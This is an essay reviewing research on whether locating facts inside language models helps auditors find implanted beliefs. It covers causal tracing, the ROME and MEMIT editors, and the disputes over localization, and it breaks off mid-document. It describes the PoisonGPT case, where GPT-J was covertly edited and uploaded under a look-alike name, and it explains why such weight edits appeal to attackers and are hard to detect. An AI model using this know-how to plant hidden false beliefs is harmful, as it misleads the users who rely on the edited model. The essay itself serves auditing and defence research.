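# Does locating a belief inside a language model help auditors find implanted beliefs?

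## Facts inside a language model, and what an auditor is asked to find

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a competent model puts most of its probability on "Seattle". It learned this fact by training on a huge body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it gets completions like this one right. Here, a belief is a claim that the model treats as true across questions and tasks. Using the word does not assume that the model is conscious.

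People can also deliberately put beliefs into a model after its original training. A weight edit makes a small, computed change to chosen weights to replace one fact with another. Further training can also implant a belief. Synthetic document finetuning, for instance, trains the model on a large set of generated documents that all presuppose the new claim. An implanted belief may be an honest correction, such as the name of a new head of government, or it may be sabotage that an auditor has to find, often in a model whose history no outsider can confirm.

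Localization means identifying the layers, neurons or directions in a model that carry or retrieve a given fact. Researchers disagree about whether it helps auditors find implanted beliefs. It seems useful because an auditor who knows where facts are stored should know where to look for tampering. The disagreement depends on how models store and retrieve facts.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

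Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Needle" becomes "Need" and "le"), and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters used throughout this research, has 28 layers. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, also called the feed-forward layer, which processes each token position separately.

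Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each one computes a contribution and adds it, so that the vector at a given position after layer l is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

with a(l) for the attention contribution and m(l) for the MLP contribution. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles on the inner workings of these models, calls the running sum the residual stream: attention and MLP sublayers "read" from it and "write" back to it by addition. Information about a fact therefore builds up over many layers, and a large contribution at one layer can swamp what other layers have added.

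The MLP sublayers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and they are where most research on stored facts has looked. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Leaving out minor terms, an MLP sublayer computes

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where x is the incoming vector, K and V are weight matrices and f is a simple function that, in the model they studied, sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K acts as a key that responds to some pattern in the text. Its response sets how much of the matching row of V, the value, goes into the output. To see what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly. Human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key in the first layer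 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows.

The evidence on values is thinner. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next word matched the actual next word of its key's top example in at most 3.5 percent of cases, which is far above chance but far too low for a lookup table. A typical input also activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68 percent of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it, so an auditor should not expect to find one memory that stores "Seattle". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value reading, describing the sublayer as a module that creates keys from its input and adds up the associated values.

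### Causal tracing on one prompt

Studies of stored facts usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). Causal tracing uses three runs of a model to find which internal states matter when the model completes such a triple. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for this purpose, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the Space Needle prompt.

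1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as written while the researcher saves every internal state. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. In the noised run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens before the first layer. The model now has no usable subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token position and one layer the researcher overwrites the noised state with the one saved from the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

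The tracing effect of a state is the amount of probability that its restoration brings back:

tracing effect = p(Seattle | noised subject, state restored) − p(Seattle | noised subject)

Full recovery on this prompt would give an effect of 0.922. Dividing effects by that figure puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes different facts comparable. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.462, its tracing effect would be 0.461, or 0.5 on this scale. Repeating the third run for every position and layer produces a map of the prompt. Researchers often restore a block of neighbouring layers together, and the Space Needle map uses blocks of ten MLP layers.

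Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15 near the middle of the network, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP contributions had a much larger peak effect than restoring attention (6.6 points against 1.6). When the researchers held the MLP sublayers at their noised values, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer recovered the lost probability. From these results they hypothesized that MLP sublayers in the middle layers take in an encoding of the subject and add its known properties to the residual stream, and that attention in the higher layers carries the result to the end of the prompt, where the model produces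 its answer.

Causal tracing, however, measures states during a single pass through the model. It doesn't directly show that the weights of those middle layers store the fact, which Meng and colleagues set out to test by changing the weights.

### Changing one fact with ROME

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes only the second weight matrix of one MLP sublayer in the middle of the network. It uses a slightly different form of the key-value idea, in which the key is the whole pattern of activity that reaches the matrix, and the matrix W as a whole maps each key to a value. Suppose an attacker wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris.

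The first step is to find the key k for the subject. ROME feeds the model short random texts that end in "Space Needle", records the activity entering W at the last subject token, and takes the average. Next comes the new value, m. An optimisation procedure searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it stands in for the MLP's output at that token, with a penalty for disturbing completions of "Space Needle is a", so that the Needle does not turn into something else altogether. The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

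W' = W + uvᵀ, with v = C⁻¹k and u = (m − Wk) / (vᵀk)

The matrix C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the sublayer normally receives. Multiplying the new matrix by the subject's key k gives exactly the new value m: W'k = Wk + u(vᵀk) = m. For any other key q, the output changes by u(vᵀq), and the choice of v keeps this change small for the keys that ordinary text produces.

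The product uvᵀ is a matrix of rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same vector. In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix has about ten million entries, and the roughly 8,000 numbers in u and v determine the change to all of them. A change this regular might be recognisable afterwards. But the change is small, the matrix it is added to is large and irregular, and an auditor without the original W cannot isolate it by subtraction.

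Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to measure edit success, meaning how far an edit makes the model give the new answer on the edited prompt and on paraphrases. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false object that the model initially gives a low probability. For example, one record changes the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. A typical record also includes two paraphrased prompts, which test whether the edit carries over to new wording, and ten "neighborhood" prompts about similar subjects, for which the original object is correct and should remain the model's answer. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false object more probable than the true one in 100 percent of cases on the edited prompt and 96.4 percent on paraphrases. On neighborhood prompts, the correct object was more probable in 75.4 percent of cases after editing, compared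 with 78.1 percent before.

These scores are high, but they cover short English prompts about one kind of knowledge. Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical beliefs. They also found that edits work in only one direction. Editing what follows "The Space Needle is" does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits. An edited triple can therefore be much narrower than a belief that holds across questions and tasks. Much of the later research on detecting edits uses CounterFact, so its results have the same limits.

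ROME belongs to a family of locate-and-edit methods, which target layers thought to store facts. Two other members and one outsider matter for auditing.

- MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, writes up to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), with a least-squares fit where ROME insists on an exact one; *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) names the looser fit as the major difference between the two objectives.
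- AlphaEdit, from *AlphaEdit* (2024) by Fang, Jiang and colleagues, first projects the change so that it has almost no effect on a large sample of keys for other facts.
- MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, skips localization and trains small auxiliary networks to turn an ordinary training gradient into a low-rank change to the weights.

### A model of unknown history

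In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of Mithril Security, showed in *PoisonGPT* how someone might use such an editor in bad faith. Their company was then developing a tool to certify where models come from. They used ROME to change one fact in GPT-J, a model released by the research group EleutherAI. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon, but it answered another question correctly. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the account name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real one. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. It did not indicate that a fact had been changed.

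Huynh and Hardouin argue that ordinary benchmarks would not catch the edit. Their only evidence is that the original and edited models differed in accuracy by 0.1 percent on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language. Such a test was unlikely to register a change to the history of spaceflight, so the result is weak evidence of how hard the edit is to find for someone who is looking. Their point about provenance is stronger. A published training recipe does not establish where a set of weights came from, because randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and retraining a large model is often too expensive anyway.

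PoisonGPT was an easy case in one respect, because the genuine GPT-J was available for download and anyone who suspected the copy could have compared the two files. *Position*, a paper on the safety risks of editing (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), describes a harder case. Someone publishes a model for summarising news and says it is a well-known open model with further training on news articles. The model summarises well, but it also contains a few political edits. Comparing it with the well-known model shows these edits mixed in with the differences that the declared training would produce anyway. Hosting platforms do not check whether a model results only from the training its publisher describes.

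Youssef and colleagues give four reasons why editing would appeal to an attacker. Free software libraries make it accessible. It also takes little data and time. Most methods need only one example of the new fact, and MEND, once its auxiliary networks are trained, can edit ten facts into a 7-billion-parameter model in under seven seconds. Editing performs well on the usual measures and leaves unrelated answers mostly unchanged. Finally, edits are hard to notice. An edited model runs no slower, ROME changes at most 1 percent of the parameters, and a user who sees the false answer will probably attribute it to the ordinary unreliability of language models.

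Youssef and colleagues also address three objections. The first is that some edits visibly damage a model. A single ROME edit can occasionally wreck its output, and long series of edits degrade it. They reply that later versions of the software fixed the single-edit failures and that other kinds of editor seem free of such side effects. The second objection is that most people use commercial models whose weights stay with the developer. In reply, they point to journalists and privacy-conscious organisations that run open models locally, and to company insiders with access to the weights. The third is that the danger is not new, since unedited models already produce falsehoods and biased text. But many methods for catching those look for systematic patterns, which one well-chosen edit need not create.

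The paper documents misuse only in researchers' own experiments with backdoors, bias, misinformation and the removal of safety training. These experiments show that the attack is feasible. It is not known how often anyone carries it out, and it would be hard to find out without good detection.

### What an auditor may have to work with

Results on detection are difficult to compare because different studies give the auditor different things. Four of them matter most.

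- The weights. Without them an auditor can only put questions to the model and study its replies. Causal tracing and any inspection of matrices require the model itself.
- A reference model, meaning a version or relative of the suspect model that the auditor knows or assumes to be clean. With the exact original of a ROME-edited model, subtracting one set of weights from the other leaves uvᵀ in one matrix and zeros everywhere else. A more distant relative gives a much noisier difference.
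- A list of suspect facts. The auditor can then examine each fact in turn. Without a list there is no natural place to start: CounterFact alone covers more than 20,000 subjects, and it is a tiny sample of what a model might have to say.
- Knowledge of the method. An auditor who knows or correctly guesses how the attacker worked can make many similar edits and train a detector on them. Against an unfamiliar method the same detector may fail.

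Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) formally define a demanding version of the task in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. The auditor has the edited matrix and all the untouched weights, but not the original matrix or any part of the edited triple. They consider it highly impractical to assume, as earlier detectors do, that the auditor has a set of possibly edited facts. Their own method for identifying the new object instead learns from 600 example matrices with known edits, which are easiest to produce when the auditor has a fair idea of the editing method. A claim that an implanted belief "can be detected" therefore means little unless it specifies what the auditor has and knows.

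### Carrying a fact, changing it, and knowing that someone did

Discussions of localization and auditing tend to conflate three questions: where the model stores a fact, where an editor can change it, and whether anyone has changed it.

Causal tracing shows which of a model's internal states hold information about the right answer as it processes a prompt. Finding where a fact can be changed requires editing a layer and measuring whether the edit succeeds. Hase and colleagues found that tracing results do not predict which layer is best to edit, although ROME's design rests partly on the assumption that facts are best edited where tracing locates them.

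An auditor needs to determine whether someone changed a fact in the model, but can examine only the model's present state. Causal tracing on the moon-landing prompt in PoisonGPT might well show which states carry "Gagarin". But a model that had learned the same error from bad training text would also have such states, and locating them in either model would not show how the name got there. Localization can help only if implanted facts differ from learned ones in a way the auditor can measure, such as an odd regularity in a weight matrix or an unusual route from subject to answer.

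## The sceptical view: where a fact is stored does not say where it can be changed

Meng and colleagues compared causal tracing with editing only on averages over many facts, and the results seemed consistent. In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether this held for individual facts. If tracing shows that the Space Needle's location is stored in an early layer and the Eiffel Tower's in a late one, editing the early layer should work better for the Space Needle than for the Eiffel Tower. They found no such pattern, and their paper started the dispute over the practical use of localization.

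### 652 facts and nine layers

The main experiment used GPT-J and about a tenth of the CounterFact dataset. The researchers kept only the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, about a third of the sample, because a fact can be located only in a model that stores it. They used ROME to write in the false object at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. Layer 6 is ROME's default for this model.

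They measured success mainly by the rewrite score, which is the rise in the false object's probability as a share of the largest rise possible:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

For instance, if an edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49 / 0.98, or 0.5. They also computed a tracing effect, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each fact and layer. To do this, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token.

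If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, the two numbers should rise together. Their correlation was weakly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. For many of the facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the early-to-middle range that ROME and MEMIT edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits within that range still overwrote these facts.

Hase and colleagues also used R², which runs from 0 (none of the variation) to 1 (all of it), to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor accounts for. The choice of layer alone gave 0.947, the tracing effect alone gave 0.016, and both together gave 0.948. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer therefore accounts for about a tenth of a percentage point more of the variation.

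Tracing measures where the old fact is stored, so writing in a new one might be the wrong task for it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on four more editing problems, some much closer to what tracing does. They used four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, and finetuning of either one layer or five, with a cap on how much any weight can change. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

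| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer alone (ROME) | Largest gain from adding tracing (any method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Restore the answer the model gave when its subject was noised | 29.4% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 85.7% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely still | 88.0% | 1.1 points |
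| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" likely even though the subject is noised | 42.2% | 3.2 points |

The result for erasure is the most surprising row. Tracing added almost nothing to the explained variance across 489 facts, even though knowing where a fact is stored would be expected to help with deleting it. Tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, which uses the same noised input as causal tracing and has little practical use. Even there, with finetuning on five layers, it raised the explained variance only from 63.4 to 66.6 percent.

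### Was there anything left to predict?

ROME's average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is hardly any variation for tracing to predict, so one would expect a correlation near zero whether or not location matters.

The same ceiling makes the choice of layer look more important than it is. Hase and colleagues' regression errors imply that rewrite scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, with nearly all the variation between layers. Eight layers averaging 0.98 and a ninth near zero would produce almost exactly that spread. The 94.7 percent figure therefore seems mainly to reflect ROME's failure at the last layer, and it isn't evidence that the choice among the other eight matters much.

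The paper's other measures largely answer this. For ROME, layer alone explains 27.9 percent of the variance in scores on paraphrased prompts, which leaves far more for tracing to explain, but adding tracing raises the figure only to 30.3 percent. For Tracing Reversal, layer also leaves most of the variance unexplained, and tracing explains little of the rest. An overall score that averages the rewrite, paraphrase and neighborhood scores was somewhat negatively related to tracing at most layers. Results were similar on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset of natural questions called zsRE, and with a different localization method that sets internal states to zero instead of restoring them.

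They also considered that facts might be so spread out that any edit changes part of them. To test this, they looked at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added only 0.2 points for ROME. The ceiling therefore weakens the headline correlation but can't explain the whole pattern.

Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that causal tracing may be noisy for single facts, since a noisy measurement correlates weakly with everything. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localization and editing, reports that the layer that tracing finds changes with the prompt. For the Eiffel Tower it was layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the sentence that led up to "Paris", and for the Space Needle it was 18 or 14. These two hand-picked facts show that the problem exists but not how common it is. If it is common, tracing's poor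 predictions may be due to measurement noise as much as to how models store facts. Under either explanation, tracing is a poor guide to a single fact.

### One layer can override others

Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME can work at layers where tracing finds little of the fact because layers' contributions add up in the residual stream. If an edit makes one layer's contribution large enough, it could outweigh those of five or ten earlier or later layers. The paper summarises this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

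They did not test it, and they point out a difficulty. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages its performance, which suggests that later layers need the right information at the right stage. If so, it is odd that a fact can enter the stream at so many points and still reach the answer.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows, formally and empirically, that ROME-style rank-one edits are linked to interventions on a single direction in a layer's activity. Such an edit can work by creating what the paper calls a dormant pathway, a route through the MLP layer that can influence the output but plays no part in how the unedited model recalls the fact. The edit can therefore succeed even if the layer stored nothing relevant. On this account, the attacker builds a second route to a different answer and leaves the old record in place.

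Causal tracing still has value, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. They claim that tracing and editing address different questions. If they are right, a successful edit can't confirm where a fact is stored either, although many interpretability studies had used edits for that purpose.

### Does a working edit show where a behaviour sits?

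Researchers typically pick a candidate location by some heuristic, edit the model there, and conclude that they found the right place when the behaviour changes as hoped. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this practice in a case where the evidence from editing looks about as strong as it can get.

The behaviour was truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 32 layers, each containing 32 attention heads (parallel units in an attention sublayer), for a total of 1,024. The test came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following a published method, inference-time intervention, Wang and Veitch trained a probe on each head to separate truthful from untruthful answers and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The method then adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output,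 in the direction from the average untruthful answer to the average truthful one.

The 16 heads at first looked special because editing them produced more truthful and informative answers than editing 16 heads chosen at random. The researchers repeated the comparison with 16 random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random edits had no noticeable effect. But the vectors and the probes came from the same activations, so where a probe is inaccurate, the vector is likely to be noisy too, and the edit may fail for that reason alone.

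A fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each location. Wang and Veitch searched for it by training rank-one changes, in the chosen heads only, on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. Editing the 16 selected heads now worked about as well as training all heads the same way, but random sets of 16 were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then trained a separate edit for each of 24 randomly drawn heads. Five of these heads matched the result of training all heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

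Location still mattered, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers rather than assess the text a model writes. But the success of an edit at one location did not show that the behaviour was located there.

The result carries over to implanted facts only by analogy. Truthfulness is a broad tendency rather than a fact triple, and the edits needed thousands of training pairs, whereas ROME needs one sentence. The edits also changed attention heads rather than MLP layers. Still, this paper is closer to auditing than the work on GPT-J is. Wang and Veitch write that even if knowledge is localized in some sense, this "does not give a way of monitoring model behavior", because changes in unrelated places can alter the same behaviour. An auditor who wanted to monitor truthfulness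 by watching a few heads would have to show that no other heads affect it, or at least that it can't change unless those heads do.

### The trouble with knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues made a bolder claim than Meng and colleagues. In 2022 they proposed that a fact is stored in two to five "knowledge neurons" in the MLP layers, and that a gradient-based search can find them. If that were true, an auditor could check a suspect fact by looking at those few neurons.

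Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, an older model trained to fill in blanks, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". By the standards of the search, grammatical number was as well localized as facts are. Yet switching these neurons off reversed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, the paper cites an evaluation on CounterFact in which neuron edits changed the answer in 47.86 percent of cases on T5-XL but only 1.66 percent on GPT-J.

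Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is not plural but often appears before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of which words occur together, and that it is a mistake to call these patterns knowledge. ROME was better at changing the edited answer, but the change was narrow. One edit changed GPT-2 XL's recommendation for a toothache to a lawyer, but its recommendation for tooth pain was still a dentist.

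The neurons identified for a fact also change with its wording. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, ran three neuron-finding methods on several phrasings of each fact. They scored each fact by the share of its neurons that turned up for more than one phrasing. On all three methods, 42 percent of facts in GPT-2, 55 percent in LLaMA2-7B and 77 percent in LLaMA3-8B fell below a fixed cut-off for having a stable set of neurons. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but editing experiments also support the finding. In LLaMA3-8B, erasing the neurons found for one phrasing of an unstable fact hardly affected the other phrasings (a generalization score of 0.04, compared with 0.30 for stable facts). Erasing the neurons for all phrasings raised the score to 0.40, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

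An auditor who finds the neurons behind one phrasing of a fact has therefore often learned something about the phrasing rather than the fact. This is a strong objection to neuron-by-neuron checks but a weaker one to localization in general, on which the critics differ. Niu and colleagues agree with Hase's team about causal tracing but reject the broader suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help change its behaviour. They think the field has studied too little of the mechanism, and that research on whole circuits, including attention, would give better control.

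### What newer models show

GPT-J dates from 2021, and Hase and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not hold for larger models. Later studies mostly support the conclusions about choosing a layer, with some corrections.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B at every layer and compared using the best layer for each fact with using one fixed layer for all facts. On CounterFact, the fixed layer scored 0.987 out of 1 for GPT-2 XL and 1 for Gemma3-12B, while using the best layer for each fact scored 1 on both. The gaps were largest on WikiBio, a harder dataset, where the fixed layer scored 0.826 on GPT-2 XL and the best layer for each fact scored 0.890. The layer picked by causal tracing scored 0.689. The best layers were in different parts of the network in different models but changed little between datasets.

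This is a cleaner version of the 2023 finding because the layers differ here, and which one is good for editing depends mainly on the model and hardly at all on the fact. The choice of layer matters, contrary to the loose claim that edits work anywhere. On zsRE, GPT-2 XL edits at randomly chosen layers scored 0.854 on the edited prompt and 0.592 on rephrased prompts, while edits at layers chosen by a gradient-based method scored 0.985 and 0.815. Tracing usually did worse than the gradient method but better than chance, so it gives some information about where to edit.

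For models that handle images as well as text, the gain from tracing is small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma3. Success on the edited input was 94.77 percent with the last three layers, 95.22 percent with layers chosen by tracing, and 96.00 percent with layers chosen separately for each input. The differences were wider on one of its two generalization measures, where the scores were 70.90, 75.01 and 76.25 in the same order. Choosing layers for each input helped there, which suggests that one fixed choice may not be enough.

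*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Tracing again pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Edits worked across a broad range of layers, but the best range overlapped with the traced one without matching it, so Park and Jo chose their layers by testing them. Moving the edit to a token after the subject made it much less effective, so tracing was again a better guide to the token than to the layer.

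The sceptical result looks weakest when the goal is to remove knowledge thoroughly. In the erasure experiment on GPT-J, an edit counted as a success if it made the right answer less likely, so a model could pass while still holding the fact but no longer expressing it. For *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, controlling where the details were stored. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. Current unlearning methods stopped the models from expressing the details, but they targeted the weights very imprecisely, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers applied a simple method to the correct weights, it erased the details and held up well against the attacks.

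*Where Identity Lives* (2026) also accepts that tracing need not predict the best layer to edit, but it finds that localized layers are important for making an image-and-text model forget selected people and little else. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) had proposed that robust edits should be made where a model looks up a fact. Location can therefore matter for removing a fact deeply even when it hardly matters for changing an answer, and an attacker who only wants a false answer does not need deep removal.

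### From editing to auditing

The experiments on GPT-J are about editing, and Hase and colleagues draw no conclusion about auditors. A sceptic can draw one from their result in four steps.

1. An attacker can write a false fact into many different layers, including layers where tracing finds little of the true fact. For short factual prompts the evidence is good, since ROME worked at eight of the nine layers tested in GPT-J. The results of Datta and colleagues add that an attacker who wants the false answer to survive rephrasing has reason to prefer some layers.
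2. The place where the model held the true fact therefore does not reveal where the attacker wrote the false one. This follows as long as attackers ignore tracing when they choose a layer for a particular fact, and the standard tools do ignore it. ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default, whatever the fact. That default is a useful clue, but an auditor gets it from reading the software's settings and needs no tracing.
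3. An auditor who inspects only the traced location can miss the edit. The nearest published support is the argument by Wang and Veitch about monitoring a few heads. It is a good reason not to watch a handful of fixed places, but a weaker one against searching the whole model. GPT-J has only 28 layers, and an auditor can look at all of them. The list that is too long to search is the list of facts.
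4. Finding where beliefs sit therefore does not help auditors discover implanted ones. This is an inference, and the editing experiments did not test it.

The experiments by Hase's team are only indirect evidence about auditing. The team traced facts in the unedited GPT-J and then measured how well edits worked. They did not trace the edited models or ask anyone to find an edit in a model of unknown history. How well an edit works is also separate from how easy it is to find, since an edit at an unlikely layer could succeed completely and still be conspicuous to someone inspecting the weights.

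The sceptical conclusion follows only if an implanted fact looks the same inside the model as a fact learned in the original training. Rewrite scores do not measure this. Boglioni and colleagues have a small result that favours the assumption. A classifier used to detect signs of their restricted training in the weights reached an F1 score of 0.485, against 0.438 for random guessing. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number.) But they were checking their own design, not attempting an audit. They had also scattered each group's changes at random over the network, whereas ROME puts one highly regular change into a single matrix.

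The hypothesis that one layer can override many also gives a reason to doubt the assumption. It is unusual for one layer to outweigh five or ten others on a particular subject, or for a model to reach an answer by a route it does not use for its other facts. Because a fact can be written almost anywhere, the traced location of the true fact is a poor guide to where an edit was made, but writing a fact almost anywhere may depend on a mechanism that an auditor could recognise. Detection experiments would need to test whether the irregularity is large enough to stand out among many thousands of ordinary facts.

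## The supporting view: better localization gives better control and better audits

Supporters of localization can accept nearly all the measurements in the sceptics' experiments, but they object to using causal tracing as the test. Causal tracing measures only effects on the final answer, so it identifies any part of the model that changes the answer, whether that part supplied the fact or only helped to express it. A method that follows the steps of recall might identify other places, and edits made there might hold up better. If so, supporters argue, an auditor would have a map of how the model normally retrieves facts and might notice a fact that reaches the output by another route.

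### Looking a fact up and expressing it

Guo, Syed and colleagues argued in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, their 2024 paper on changing and deleting facts, that better localization gives better control. They call causal tracing and similar methods "output tracing" because these methods rank the parts of a model only by their effect on the output. Their alternative relies on earlier studies that divide recall into stages, much as Meng and colleagues had hypothesized. These stages include fact lookup, where MLP layers add information about the subject, and attribute extraction, where later attention heads and MLPs turn that information into an answer.

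The researchers used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and two sets of facts. One set pairs each of 1,567 athletes with basketball, baseball or football. The other contains the CounterFact facts for which the model assigns the right answer a probability above 50 percent. They located the lookup layers differently for each set.

- For the athletes, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal states, to name the sport after each layer. Its accuracy climbed steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models. They took the MLPs in that range to be the lookup layers.
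- CounterFact answers are too varied for such a probe, so they used path patching, which corrupts the signal on a single path between two parts of the model. They first found the heads and MLPs that act directly on the answer. They then looked for the MLPs that affect the answer most by way of those parts, and counted these as the lookup layers.

Output tracing mostly selected parts of the model outside the lookup layers. Attribution patching, a fast approximation of causal tracing, tended to select later MLPs in all three models. Causal tracing selected some of the lookup layers, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. Guo and colleagues then finetuned only the parts each method had selected, adding terms to the training objective to protect the model's knowledge of other facts and its handling of ordinary text. They gave output tracing, fact lookup and a random selection the same number of trainable parameters.

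### How the edits held up

Which parts the researchers changed made little difference on the training prompts, but it mattered when they asked about the same facts in multiple-choice form. When the researchers assigned a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, only the edits in the lookup layers carried over well to these questions, beating the other methods by more than 40 percent in accuracy on the new answer. The lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice and paraphrased questions about facts in CounterFact.

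In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. Lower is better in the first two columns of results. MMLU is a broad exam, used here to check for general damage.

| Parts trained | Still correct, original prompt | Still correct, multiple choice | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
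| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

With attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport on the trained prompt but still chose it from a list three times in four. However, training the whole model without localization came fairly close to the lookup edits. Much of the contrast in the table therefore comes from output tracing's poor results, a point on which Guo and colleagues agree with Hase's team.

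The relearning test gave similar results. The researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. Up to 63 percent of the forgotten answers came back after edits chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after lookup edits. The paper's appendix again describes training the whole model, all MLPs or a random selection as competitive. On CounterFact, no more than 7 percent came back with any method, so the test barely distinguished the methods there. The evidence is strong that lookup layers are a better target than traced layers, but weaker that targeting them is better than not targeting at all.

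These experiments have no independent record of where the facts are stored. Boglioni and colleagues created one by deciding in advance which weights would hold their invented people's details. They scored unlearning methods by how well the changes separated those weights from the rest, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. On email addresses, AlphaEdit scored 0.500, the best ordinary method 0.515, and a method that had been given the right weights 0.915. That last method also leaked the fewest email addresses under attack. For phone and driver's licence numbers, though, such precision wasn't necessary, since the ordinary method that scored about 0.515 resisted the attack equally well. AlphaEdit was also at a disadvantage in this scoring because it selects whole layers and so could not match a scattered set of individual weights.

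Besides the location of knowledge, its separation from other knowledge also matters. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models that kept different pieces of knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

### About twenty neurons per fact

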